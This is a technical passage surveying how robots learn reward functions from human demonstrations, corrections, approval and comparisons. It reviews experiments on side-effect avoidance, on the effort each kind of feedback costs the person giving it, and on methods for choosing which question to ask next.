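In general, let $\Delta\Phi$ be the difference in feature totals between two trajectories that are possible in the room, and $w^*$ the true weights. Suppose there is a direction $u$ in which no two trajectories differ, so that $u \cdot \Delta\Phi = 0$ for every pair. Then

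$$(w^* + \varepsilon u)\cdot\Delta\Phi = w^*\cdot\Delta\Phi$$

for any number $\varepsilon$, and the altered weights rank all trajectories exactly as the true ones do. In the room with the vases, $u$ moves some of the penalty from the rug to the vases. A second room with a bare rug would settle the matter. Larian and colleagues prove that whenever a second environment allows differences that the first one doesn't, some wrong set of weights fits all possible feedback from the first and fails in the second.

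The researchers generated 200 six-cell layouts to see how common the problem is. Demonstrations alone left only a thin range of possible weights in some layouts, but a much wider range in others, typically those with more cells of the first of the two types. Adding comparisons might have resolved part of the remaining ambiguity.

They also built a teaching program that first picks environments that offer different inequalities, then picks feedback within them. They tried it on 50 gridworlds and 50 mazes containing lava, keeping 10 of each for testing. They measured *regret*, the true reward a robot loses by acting on its learned weights. In the test gridworlds, the program reduced regret to zero with every kind of feedback. The same number of responses spread at random over the environments left substantially more regret. The program used about 4 gridworlds and 6 mazes with demonstrations,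 compared with about 6 gridworlds and 12 mazes with emergency stops.

In the lava mazes, contrary to the general order, emergency stops taught the robot more than comparisons did when responses were random. Entering lava carried by far the heaviest penalty, and most stops came just before the robot entered it. Two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, so most comparisons were about details. Reward ambiguity gives equal importance to all directions in the space of weights, but a person trying to prevent a side effect cares mainly about one. An intervention at the edge of the rug may therefore be more useful than its place in the order suggests.

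All these results assume a teacher who knows the true weights and never makes mistakes. The program also has access to the layout of every environment it can teach in.

### Experiments with simulated teachers

In most experiments that compare kinds of feedback, a program played the teacher. This makes it practical to collect thousands of responses, and the researchers can check the result against penalties they set themselves. But a simulated teacher doesn't get tired or change its standards unless someone programs it to.

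Saisubramanian and colleagues ran the comparison closest to the rug problem. They used two tasks, each with five 15-by-15 grids. In box pushing, harm to some surfaces was severe, with a penalty of 10, and harm to others was mild, with a penalty of 5. In driving, a car could move slowly, at a cost of 2 per move, or fast, at a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashed water, which was a severe side effect if a pedestrian was nearby and a mild one otherwise. The researchers increased the feedback to as many as 7,000 responses and measured the average penalty over 100 trials.

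Corrections reduced the penalty with the fewest responses. Strict approval, which rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced it within 500 responses. Lenient approval did worse because the teacher never objected to mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but often remained worse than the other kinds even with more feedback.

That is nearly the reverse of what the theory of constraints predicts, probably mainly because the robot interprets demonstrations differently. In the theory, it concludes that the demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative, whereas under the mismatch rule it only checks whether its own planned action matches the person's. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the demonstrations supplied too few examples of harm and none from places the teacher didn't visit. Sometimes the demonstrated route was also longer than the slack allowed,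 so the robot couldn't have followed it anyway.

The ranking changed when the researchers blocked every route in box pushing that avoided damage. Strict approval did worse, because its labels don't separate mild harm from severe harm. Demonstrations now did as well as the other methods. The researchers don't explain why, but a teacher who can't avoid harm has to demonstrate a way through it, which gives the robot examples from the places where harm occurs.

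The design favours approval in one respect, because box pushing uses only two features, whether the robot is pushing and the surface type. With three surface types, that makes six combinations. In the invented room, about 22 of 500 random questions would involve pushing the box onto the rug, which is plenty for six combinations. If the harm depended on a dozen features, 500 questions might cover very few of the combinations. The robot became worse at avoiding the damage when the researchers removed the surface type and left only whether it was pushing.

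Other work separates the two things an agent can learn from a correction, that it did something wrong and what to do instead. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* compares several forms of correction in three simulated environments. Learners consistently needed the fewest corrections to satisfy the teacher when they received the right action.

Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) studied spoken corrections in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*. Their motivating example is a table-wiping robot that must be gentle with almonds but firm with marker pen. In the simplified version they tested, the agent saw a coloured shape and chose the speed, energy and direction of a movement. The teacher said "yes" if the movement obeyed all the rules. Otherwise, the teacher gave a full correction, such as "no, when you see red squares do it gently", or a partial one, such as "no, do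 it gently".

A partial correction leaves the agent to work out what the rule applies to. If the object is a red square, the rule could concern red things, squares or only red squares. The agent counts the correction as evidence for all three. If the teacher later says "yes" to a vigorous movement on a red circle, the agent counts that against the rule about red things.

Each experiment had five trials of 100 situations each. The table shows the average number of situations in which the agent made a mistake, which Appelgren and Lascarides call regret.

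| Agent | All rules stated in full | Half the rules stated only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from everything the teacher says | 5 | 11 |
| Ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Learns only from "yes" and "no" | 10 | 16 |
| Doesn't learn from examples of the wrong manner | 10 | 22 |
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |

Using the content of the corrections removed about half the mistakes in one experiment and a third in the other. Some of this gap comes from differences between the learners, not the feedback. The agent that used only "yes" and "no" generalised poorly because it treated each coloured object as a separate case and didn't represent "red" as a range of shades. The agent in the fourth row received the full corrections but didn't use the fact that "no, gently" means the last movement wasn't gentle. With partly stated rules, it did worse than the agent that ignored the words. The averages are also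 rough because each experiment had only five trials.

The largest comparison is in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, where Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. In six environments the agent made a simulated body walk, run or swim, in three it drove on roads, and in one it controlled a robot arm. The kinds of feedback were demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, ratings from 1 to 10, *descriptions* (which assign a reward to a group of similar states and actions), and preferences between two such groups. For each kind, they generated 10,000 responses, used them to train a model to predict rewards, and then trained an agent on the predicted rewards.

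No kind of feedback was best in every task. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions usually produced the best agents, but demonstrations did in the swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice in practice, had no general advantage. The simulated teacher computed each description by averaging true rewards, which gave the agent something close to the reward it was meant to learn, so the success of descriptions is less surprising. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

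They then added errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. The models that learned from descriptions lost the least agreement with the true reward, and those that learned from ratings and comparisons lost more. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the agents that learned from corrections. The researchers suspect that errors mostly flip the order of nearly equal trajectories, so the model learns to concentrate on clear differences.

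The experiment also casts doubt on agreement with the true reward as a measure of what an agent has learned. Agents controlling a simulated humanoid body performed almost as well as experts, although their learned rewards agreed poorly with the true one. With a four-legged body, agreement was high but the agents did worse. Counting how many reward functions remain possible, as in the theory of constraints, may therefore predict an agent's behaviour poorly.

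These results are weak evidence about which kind is best when feedback is scarce, because every kind had 10,000 responses. The tasks also rewarded performance, such as running fast, rather than the avoidance of side effects. Corrections were the weakest of five kinds in an early trial with a running task, but they did best in box pushing. When someone corrects its running style, the agent gets better at something it is already trying to do, whereas a correction at the edge of the rug gives it information that its reward function leaves out.

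### Approval from real users

The best evidence from real users is more favourable to approval. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people lead a computer-controlled follower in a game where the two collect sets of matching cards. The leader typed instructions and, while the follower carried them out, could press a button at any time to rate its actions good or bad. The follower had already learned from 456 games between two humans, which served as demonstrations.

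The program turned button presses into labels on actions. It allowed 0.2 seconds for the person to react, then labelled an action +1 or −1 depending on which signal was more frequent before the next action began. About 63 per cent of actions received a label this way. An unlabelled action took the label of the next labelled one if there was one within eight steps, which raised the share to 82 per cent. About 7 per cent of the labels were wrong.

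After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent on everything collected so far. Over 11 rounds and 46,573 instructions, the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent. To check whether part of this came from people learning to give easier instructions, the researchers let users play with the first and last versions of the agent side by side, without saying which was which. The first version now reached 70.4 per cent and the last 83.6, so roughly a fifth of the improvement came from the users.

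A second experiment compared approval with demonstrations. In each round, one agent learned from 200 games of approval and another from the same number of games between two humans. The two improved about equally over three rounds, after which the human games ran out. Disapproval also mattered. In the fourth round, an agent that learned only from positive signals reached 76.8 per cent, against 81.0 for one that learned from both positive and negative signals.

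This is consistent with the finding that a single demonstration gives an agent more information than a single verdict. Suhr and Artzi matched the number of games, and one game can contain many verdicts. The verdicts also concerned what the agent was doing at the time, whereas demonstrations may include a lot that it could already do.

A verdict carries less information as the agent improves, because approval becomes easier to predict. In the first round, users approved about 45 per cent of actions and disapproved of 10 per cent. By the last round, they approved 60 per cent and disapproved of 5 per cent. Even without errors, an average verdict could have carried at most about 0.7 bits in the first round and 0.4 in the last.

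Approval also worked for a much weaker agent. Suhr and Artzi started one agent with only 144 games of demonstrations, and it carried out 34.8 per cent of instructions correctly. By the fifth round, after learning from 800 games of approval, it reached 64.2 per cent. It improved much faster than the agents that started with all 456 games of demonstrations. Those agents had reached 70.6 per cent before receiving any approval, however, so 800 games of approval had not yet made up for the 312 missing games of demonstrations. Because the agent started so weak, users rated only 2 per cent of their first-round games with it positively.

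## What each kind of feedback costs the person

Suhr and Artzi found that approval and demonstrations improved their agent about equally when both came from the same number of games. But a demonstration game took more effort because it needed a second person to play the follower, while an approval game needed only a leader with a button.

Researchers have no agreed way to add up these burdens. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) reports that most studies measure how long the teaching takes, how mentally demanding people say it is, or both. Time alone misses much of the burden, and people's ratings of mental effort vary greatly, so it is clearer to treat each burden separately.

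| Cost | Approval | Correction | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per response | Seconds, plus the time to see what happened | Seconds, plus the wait for a mistake | As long as the task takes |
| Mental effort | Working out what an action leads to | Noticing trouble in time and finding something better | Planning the whole task |
| Physical effort | A button press | Anything from a word to moving a robot arm | The same, for the whole task |
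| Skill | Recognising acceptable behaviour | Taking over partway through | Doing the whole task with the robot's controls |
| Continuous watching | Only if given live | Yes, unless the agent calls for help | No |

### Why a one-bit answer can be hard

Approving a move takes one button press, but most of the work is deciding whether to approve. A single move shows little about where the box is going, so the person has to picture the room and judge whether the harm is bad enough to reject the move. Someone demonstrating the task can already see the room. Some random questions are also ambiguous, such as whether the robot may push the box into an empty corner. That move is harmless but useless, and the person may not know whether the robot is asking about harm or usefulness.

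People who give approval while the agent acts can see the context, but it can be unclear which action their approval refers to. Cui and colleagues point to an experiment in which people used rewards both to judge what the agent had just done and to express what they expected it to do next.

Telling people what to look at helps them give feedback. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, had 12 people compare pairs of simulated movements by a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. When the robot first named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop, participants found the questions easier and reported a lower workload, though one wasn't sure how much to prioritise that feature over the others. The questions were comparisons, but someone approving a single action also needs to know what to judge it by.

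### Four ways of answering, compared directly

The most thorough comparison of these costs is by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*. They recruited 150 online workers and kept the data of 144, half of whom worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on captioning photographs. Everyone tried four ways of teaching, in varying order, with five questions for each:

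- *Showing* meant landing the craft with four keys, or typing a one-word caption.
- *Categorizing* meant giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a video of a landing, or to a caption.
- *Sorting* meant picking the better of two videos or two captions.
- *Evaluating* meant marking the best part of a landing video with a slider, or the parts of a photograph that best justified its caption.

While answering, participants also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. A slower reaction is supposed to mean that the main task is using more of the person's attention. The table gives the statistically significant differences and the order of preference.

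| Measure | Landing | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Rated mental effort | Evaluating highest; sorting above categorizing | Evaluating highest |
| Time to answer | Evaluating longest; sorting longer than the other two | Evaluating longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Showing and categorizing above sorting and evaluating | Showing highest, then categorizing |
| Frustration, needless complexity, difficulty of use | Evaluating worst on all three | Evaluating worst on all three; sorting more complex than categorizing |
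| Overall confidence | Evaluating lowest | Evaluating lowest; showing above sorting |
| Reaction to the circle | Slower in showing than in categorizing | Fastest in evaluating |
| Order of preference | Showing, sorting, categorizing, evaluating | Categorizing, sorting, showing, evaluating |

Koppol and colleagues expected feedback to take more effort when there were more possible responses. But demonstrations, which allowed by far the most, were among the easiest to give, perhaps because someone steering a spacecraft doesn't consider every possible flight. A response can therefore carry a lot of information without feeling like much work.

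The reaction times contradict the ratings. People rated evaluating as the hardest, yet in the caption task they reacted to the circle fastest while evaluating. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on these questions and so had more chances to respond to the circle. In the landing task, people found showing easy but reacted more slowly while doing it, perhaps because steering keeps both eyes and hands busy. The reaction times may be the more useful measure for someone who has to teach a robot while minding a child.

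Koppol and colleagues class corrections as a form of evaluating, but no participant in their study corrected anything, so their results for evaluating apply to corrections only by inference. Corrections could be easier or harder than what participants did. Finding the best stretch of a video is an unfamiliar task with no obvious answer, whereas a box heading for a rug is easy to spot. But a correction also requires the person to come up with a better action, under time pressure.

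Participants in the landing task categorized whole landings, so the good result for categorizing doesn't mean that approving isolated actions is easy. Showing might also have done worse if people had steered a real arm with seven joints instead of pressing four keys.

### Moving a robot by hand

Merker and colleagues measured the physical effort of demonstrating by comparing two of their own experiments. In the experiment with comparisons, 12 people answered 20 on-screen questions per condition. In the earlier one, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 other people guided a real robot arm by hand, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks per condition. These corrective demonstrations were meant to fill in what earlier ones had left unclear. Both groups completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire usually scored from 0 to 100.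 Merker and colleagues compared the scores only for conditions in which the robot had explained what it was unsure about.

Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for the comparisons and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physical demand accounts for about two thirds of that difference. Without it, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7.

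Different people did the two tasks, so a difference between the groups could be mistaken for a difference between the methods. People also use rating scales differently, and nobody rated both methods. Pushing a robot arm around is, as expected, more tiring than clicking, and the gap in physical demand is too large for these problems to explain. The overall result is much less certain. Based on the published statistics, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of demonstrations to about 18 in favour of comparisons. The study therefore doesn't show that the two are equally demanding mentally. It also didn't test approval or report how much the robot learned per unit of effort.

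Guiding an arm by hand may still be easier than the usual alternative, *teleoperation*, in which the person steers the robot from a distance with a handheld device or a camera that tracks their hand. *DexDirect* (2026) compared a hand-guided system with two teleoperation systems. Overall workload was 2.01 for hand guidance and 3.08 and 3.81 for the others, on a different scale from the one above. Mental demand was 1.77 with hand guidance and 3.19 with the better teleoperation system, and frustration was 1.47 and 2.79. People had to move the arm themselves, but they didn't have to translate their own movements into the robot's.

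Hand guidance also takes less practice. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025), 12 computer science or engineering students practised each method until they felt ready to give successful demonstrations. They needed less time for hand guidance than for teleoperation with a virtual-reality controller or a *spacemouse*, a knob that moves in all directions. However, they preferred teleoperation for collecting data on a large scale.

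### Watching and being interrupted

Corrections are short, but someone has to be watching when the agent makes a mistake. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings, people were in control for about one step in five and watched during the rest.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, express the burden on a supervisor as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of times the person has to take over, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average number of actions per takeover. The formula makes frequent interruptions expensive even if each is short.

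The researchers tested their own system, ThriftyDAgger, with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots threading a ring onto a peg. In one condition the learning was *human-gated*, meaning that the person watched all three robots and decided when to step in. In the other three, the robots called for help according to different rules, and the person played a card-matching game between calls. ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail.

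With human gating, people took control 10.6 times on average and steered for 533 of 793 seconds. With ThriftyDAgger, they took control 7.9 times and steered for 365 of 626 seconds. In both conditions, people weren't steering for about 260 seconds. They spent that time watching under human gating, while under ThriftyDAgger they found 33 pairs of cards. The robots also completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger, 9.2 against 5.1. Human gating took longer partly because the computer was slower when it had to draw all three robots at once.

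Letting the robot call for help didn't always reduce the burden. An older system, SafeDAgger, interrupted people 22.1 times on average, and they found only 17.7 pairs. Participants rated it and human gating as more mentally demanding and more frustrating than the other two systems. They complained about SafeDAgger's repeated requests in very similar situations, and about having to keep track of three robots with human gating.

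Fewer interruptions can also mean more work. When Hoque and colleagues trained a single robot for 10,000 steps, ThriftyDAgger handed control to the person 84 times, compared with 124 times under human gating. But the person kept control for much longer each time, for a total of about 4,150 steps instead of 1,700. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden only if each switch took the person longer than about 61 steps. The formula leaves out time spent watching, though, and under human gating the person also had to watch the robot for the other 8,300 or so steps.

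Newer measures have the same gap. *I3L* (2026), on robots that move around while handling objects, records the number of takeovers in each attempt, the share of time the person is in control and the total seconds the takeovers last. An attempt with no takeovers scores zero on all three, even if somebody watched the whole attempt. Anyone comparing methods should therefore also record how long the person had to pay attention.

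In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a physical robot while also classifying objects, and struggled to divide their attention. A learned rule for when to alert them led to fewer alerts, lower workload and better performance than a fixed threshold. When participants decided for themselves whether to step in, they mainly looked for signs that the robot had stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had already explored. Neither these signs nor alerts triggered by lack of progress would reveal a side effect like the box-pushing robot's damage to the rug, which it crosses at full speed.

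### Skill at stepping in

A person who can recognise a mistake may still correct it badly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts steered it away from the trouble, whereas less experienced people often chose points that led to detours. Waiting makes sense if the robot might recover by itself, but it works poorly for protecting a rug, because the rug is already damaged by the time the trouble is visible.

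People also find it difficult to know when to stop correcting. Five users in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025) said that corrections were hard to time. Non-experts tended to keep correcting until the task ended, which turns a short correction into something close to a demonstration.

In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make corrections easier. Their system blends the person's commands with the robot's own planned movement instead of giving the person full control. Fourteen novices used both blended and full control. Half taught a robot to put a can in a cupboard, and half taught it to scoop almonds. Blending shortened successful attempts and reduced the number of steps on which people intervened. The workload ratings were inconclusive, so it's unclear whether blending made the work feel easier.

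The novices' corrections also taught the robot less than those of two of the researchers. In the almond task, training on corrections that novices made with full control reduced the robot's rate of complete success to zero. Novices' blended corrections improved the robot, but less than the researchers' did. The equipment may explain part of the gap, because the researchers used a virtual-reality controller and the novices used a spacemouse. Still, if someone has to discard or repair corrections afterwards, the time spent giving them doesn't account for all the effort involved.

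### When many cheap answers cost more than one expensive one

A robot usually learns less from each piece of feedback when that feedback is easier to give. Bıyık (2025) points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that comparisons and ratings spare people the work of demonstrating but can require many more rounds. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants either compared every pair of options or described what they wanted in their own words. They rated the comparisons as more burdensome on every scale, although each one required only a choice.

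We can compare such trade-offs by dividing the time a response takes by the information it provides. Suppose the robot is choosing among eight routes. The person needs 5 seconds to watch and judge one route and 15 seconds to demonstrate one, and never makes mistakes. The table uses the bit counts calculated earlier for a demonstration and for a single approval verdict.

| Acceptable routes out of eight | Seconds per bit, demonstration | Seconds per bit, approval | Longest demonstration that would still be cheaper |
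|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 28 seconds |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 12 seconds |
| 4 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 36.1 | 6.2 | 3 seconds |

Demonstration takes less time if only one route is acceptable, and approval takes less if two or more are. Other burdens on the person can change which is better. For example, if the person finds moving the arm twice as unpleasant per second as judging a route, the 15 seconds of demonstration count as 30, and approval is less of a burden even when only one route is acceptable.

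Whether approval or demonstration takes less time also depends on practice. When only one route is acceptable, the agent needs 4.4 verdicts on average to find it, because each rejection leaves fewer candidates. Giving those verdicts takes the person about 22 seconds, and demonstrating the route takes 7 seconds less. If the person first needs two minutes to learn the controls, demonstrating saves time overall only from the eighteenth such task onwards.

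When four routes are acceptable, approval takes the person a third as much effort per bit of information as a demonstration. But if more than about one in six approval verdicts is wrong and the demonstrations contain no mistakes, demonstrations take less effort per bit.

Whether a correction takes less of the person's time than a demonstration depends on how often the robot goes wrong. Suppose again that only one route is acceptable, and that the person takes 5 seconds to replace a bad route with it. The correction then provides as much information as the 15-second demonstration, and takes less time if the person watches for less than 10 seconds per mistake. That may be true of a robot that has just started learning. Once the robot makes only one mistake an hour, each correction adds an hour of watching, unless the person has to watch anyway, as a safety driver in a self-driving car does.

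## Choosing which feedback to ask for, and in what order

The value of feedback depends on what the agent has already learned, so a demonstration can be the best thing to ask for at the start of teaching but a waste of time later. After each answer, some systems therefore reconsider what to ask for next and in what form.

### INQUIRE, step by step

Fitzgerald and colleagues designed INQUIRE for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of moves and the number of rug squares in the invented room. The robot has to find the weights. It starts with a set of random guesses and repeats five steps:

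1. The robot generates random trajectories from its current state. These serve as candidates for comparisons, corrections and approval, and as a sample of the demonstrations the person could give.
2. For each possible question, it uses the Boltzmann-rational model to calculate how probable each answer would be under each guess.
3. It computes how much information each question should provide and keeps the best question of each kind.
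4. It divides these scores by the logarithm of what each kind of question costs the person, and asks the question with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to the earlier ones and adjusts every guess to make all the answers as probable as possible. The average of the guesses is its current estimate.

Up to a constant factor, the score in step 3 is

$$I(q)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{w}\sum_{c}P(c\mid w,q)\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid w,q)}{\bar P(c\mid q)}$$

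where $M$ is the number of guesses $w$, $c$ is a possible answer to question $q$, and $\bar P$ is the average probability of that answer over all the guesses. A question scores highly when each guess predicts the answer confidently but the guesses disagree. Suppose half the guesses penalise the rug heavily and half ignore it. A comparison between the straight route and the detour would separate the two halves, so it is worth almost 1 bit. A comparison between an 18-move detour and a 20-move one is worth almost nothing, because every guess predicts that the person will pick the shorter one.

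Asking a person to choose between two nearly identical routes also tells the robot almost nothing, because it would expect a coin toss whatever the person prefers. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that an older criterion gives its top score to a choice between two identical trajectories, because it looks only for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Their example is a self-driving car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. In their tests on two simulated tasks and a real robot arm, people found questions easier to answer when they were chosen by how much the robot could expect to learn from the answer, rather than by the older criterion.

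The logarithm in step 4 weakens the effect of cost. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the cost at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question. A demonstration costs four times as much as a yes-or-no question, but the logarithm of its cost is only 1.86 times as large. In the earlier case, where two of eight routes are acceptable, a demonstration provides 2 bits and a yes-or-no question provides 0.81. Dividing by cost favours the yes-or-no question, at 0.16 against 0.10, but dividing by the natural logarithm of cost favours the demonstration, at 0.67 against 0.50.

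The units of cost matter too. If the costs are 200 and 50 instead of 20 and 5, the ratio of their logarithms falls to 1.35, and a cost of 1 makes the robot divide by zero because its logarithm is zero. For costs measured in seconds, it is probably better to divide by the cost itself than by its logarithm.

Another rule, used as a baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), chooses between asking about a preference and asking for a demonstration of a skill by subtracting a scaled cost from the expected gain. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the feedback that guarantees the largest reduction in error, whatever the answer is. A cautious rule like this would avoid asking "Is this the best of the eight routes?", because the answer provides little information unless it is yes.

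### What INQUIRE asked for

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE with simulated teachers on four problems: estimating eight numbers directly, controlling a simple mechanical system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all questions were assumed to take the same effort to answer, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then only for comparisons, though it sometimes returned to demonstrations in the landing task. In the number-estimation problem, where demonstrations weren't available, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons.

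With the costs above, INQUIRE asked more yes-or-no questions. It asked them at the start in the mechanical system, in the middle in number estimation, and throughout the landing task.

INQUIRE learned better on average than agents that used only one kind of feedback, and better than a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when all 20 questions had to start from the same state. A person who shows the best route twice from the same place gives nearly the same demonstration each time. After the first, the robot can predict the second from any of its remaining guesses, so it expects to learn almost nothing from it.

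In the invented room, the 18-move detour showed only that the person would make at least 1.5 extra moves to avoid each square of rug. A demonstration from a start where the detour took 20 extra moves would narrow the range further. If the person still went round, the figure would be at least 5, and if they crossed the four squares of rug, it would be at most 5. Repeating a demonstration helps catch mistakes, but the simulated teachers always gave the best answer they could find.

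Perfect teachers probably also make demonstrations look more effective than they would be on a real robot, where they are hard to give well. The simulated robots started untrained, with random weights. A box-pushing robot that already delivers the box has less to learn from watching somebody deliver it, so it may not need to start with a demonstration.

### Choosing where to ask

INQUIRE takes the robot's current state as given. Anand and Saisubramanian also let the robot choose the states it asks about, in a method they call *adaptive feedback selection*. Their robot already has a reward function for its task and only has to learn whether each action causes no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

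The robot first groups states with similar features. In the invented room, the groups might be bare floor, rug with the box and rug without it. In each round, the robot picks a batch of *critical states*, with at least one from every group and more from groups where the person's last answers contradicted its predictions. One unexpected answer about the rug therefore leads to more questions about the rug, whereas only about one in 22 random questions would concern it.

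The robot measures contradiction with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a number that is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of the other. The later journal version, by Anand and colleagues (2026), gives an example with four actions in one state. The robot predicted that all four were harmless, but the labels based on the person's feedback mark one as severe. So the labels are 75 per cent harmless and 25 per cent severe, while the prediction was 100 per cent harmless.

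Strictly, the divergence here is infinite, because the robot gave severe harm a probability of zero. A working program has to replace such zeros with small numbers. If the prediction is 98 per cent harmless, 1 per cent mild and 1 per cent severe, the divergence is 0.60. After retraining, the robot predicts two harmless actions, one mild and one severe, and the divergence falls to 0.30.

The robot uses the divergence that remains after retraining to choose the form of its next questions. Both versions of the article call this number "information gain", which is misleading, because it measures how much the retrained model still disagrees with the labels. A small value is good. That explains why the preprint's formula divides by it:

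$$U(f)=\frac{\psi(f)}{V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person answers a question in format $f$, $V_f$ is the disagreement that remained the last time they answered in that format, and $C(f)$ is the burden on the person. The square root gives more weight to formats the robot has rarely used. In it, $t$ is the number of the current round, $n_f$ is the number of answers received in format $f$, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

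Suppose that in round 10 the robot has received one set of approvals and eight sets of corrections. The person answers approval questions 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1, and the remaining disagreement was 0.6. They give corrections 60 per cent of the time at a cost of 2, and the remaining disagreement was 0.1. The score is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0 for approval and 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 for corrections, so the robot asks for corrections again.

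The rule has two weaknesses. First, the remaining disagreement is also small when the answers confirm what the robot already predicted, so a format can score well without teaching the robot anything. Second, the journal version compares how many actions have each label, not which actions have it. If the person marks only "right" as severe and the robot predicts only "down" as severe, the divergence is zero. Because the robot can stop asking once the divergence falls below a set threshold, it could stop with the wrong action marked. Comparing the labels action by action avoids this problem.

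### Does adaptive selection help?

In three simulated tasks, adaptive feedback selection caused about as much harm as alternatives such as always using the format that took the person the least effort or always using the one they were most likely to answer, or less. Avoiding harm can make the robot slower, however. In a navigation task where every route did some damage, the robot using adaptive selection scored 64.8 on average (lower is better), compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew the true penalties and 36.1 for one that ignored side effects, so it took longer detours than the damage justified. In a task with vases, its score was close to that of the fully informed robot.

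The strongest evidence for choosing states carefully comes from the journal version, in which Anand and colleagues had 30 people teach a robot arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box without hitting other objects. Each person first tried four questions in each format, then rated how likely they were to answer such questions and how much effort answering took. The robot used these ratings as the probability of getting an answer and the effort required for each format.

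| Method | Average penalty for side effects | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 1.21 |
| Format chosen by the person's estimated reliability | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 0.37 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 1.57 |

Removing either part of the method nearly tripled the penalty. The method's lead over Ghosal and colleagues' reliability-based method is only about one standard error and could be due to chance. Workload was also slightly lower, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

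In the preprint's experiments, corrections reduced harm with the fewest responses when the robot used a single format. Combining two formats often helped, but the best order varied between tasks, which makes a fixed schedule hard to write in advance. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a task where the robot could avoid harm by wrapping a box before pushing it, but after corrections in the vase task, where some harm was unavoidable.

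### Why demonstrations usually come before comparisons

Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot is going to collect both demonstrations and comparisons, and chooses its own comparisons, collecting the demonstrations first provides at least as much information as the reverse order.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the person cares about the rug or whether they care about the vases, and all four combinations are equally likely. It will receive one demonstration, which happens to show whether the rug matters, and it can ask for one comparison. If the demonstration comes first, the robot can ask about the vases and end up with 2 bits of information. If the comparison comes first, the robot may ask about the rug, and it ends up with only 1 bit because the demonstration gives the same answer. If it happens to ask about the vases instead, it gets 2 bits, the same as when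 the demonstration comes first.

In general, the total information is

$$I(w;D,q)=I(w;D)+I(w;q\mid D)$$

where $w$ is the true set of weights, $D$ is the demonstrations and $q$ is the answers to the comparisons. The term $I(w;D)$ is the same in both orders. A robot that has already seen the demonstrations can pick the comparisons that make $I(w;q\mid D)$ largest, and could always fall back on the ones it would have asked anyway.

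The argument assumes that demonstrations are *passive*, meaning that the person would give the same ones regardless of what the robot had asked before. If the robot's questions show the person what it is uncertain about, or if the robot picks the starting state, a later demonstration may be better. The proof also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so it doesn't cover people whose demonstrations are wrong in a consistent direction.

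For several comparisons, the result holds if the robot plans the best possible sequence of questions. That is usually too hard to compute, so Bıyık and colleagues have the robot pick the best next question each time, a shortcut they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. In their simulations with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first was consistently better, but only slightly.

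Whether the robot got a demonstration mattered much more than when it got one. To match what the robot learned from one demonstration and ten comparisons, a robot without a demonstration needed 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 with a simulated arm. Three demonstrations instead of one helped in the driving and landing tasks but made learning worse with the arm, where good demonstrations were harder to produce. Poor demonstrations make the robot confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

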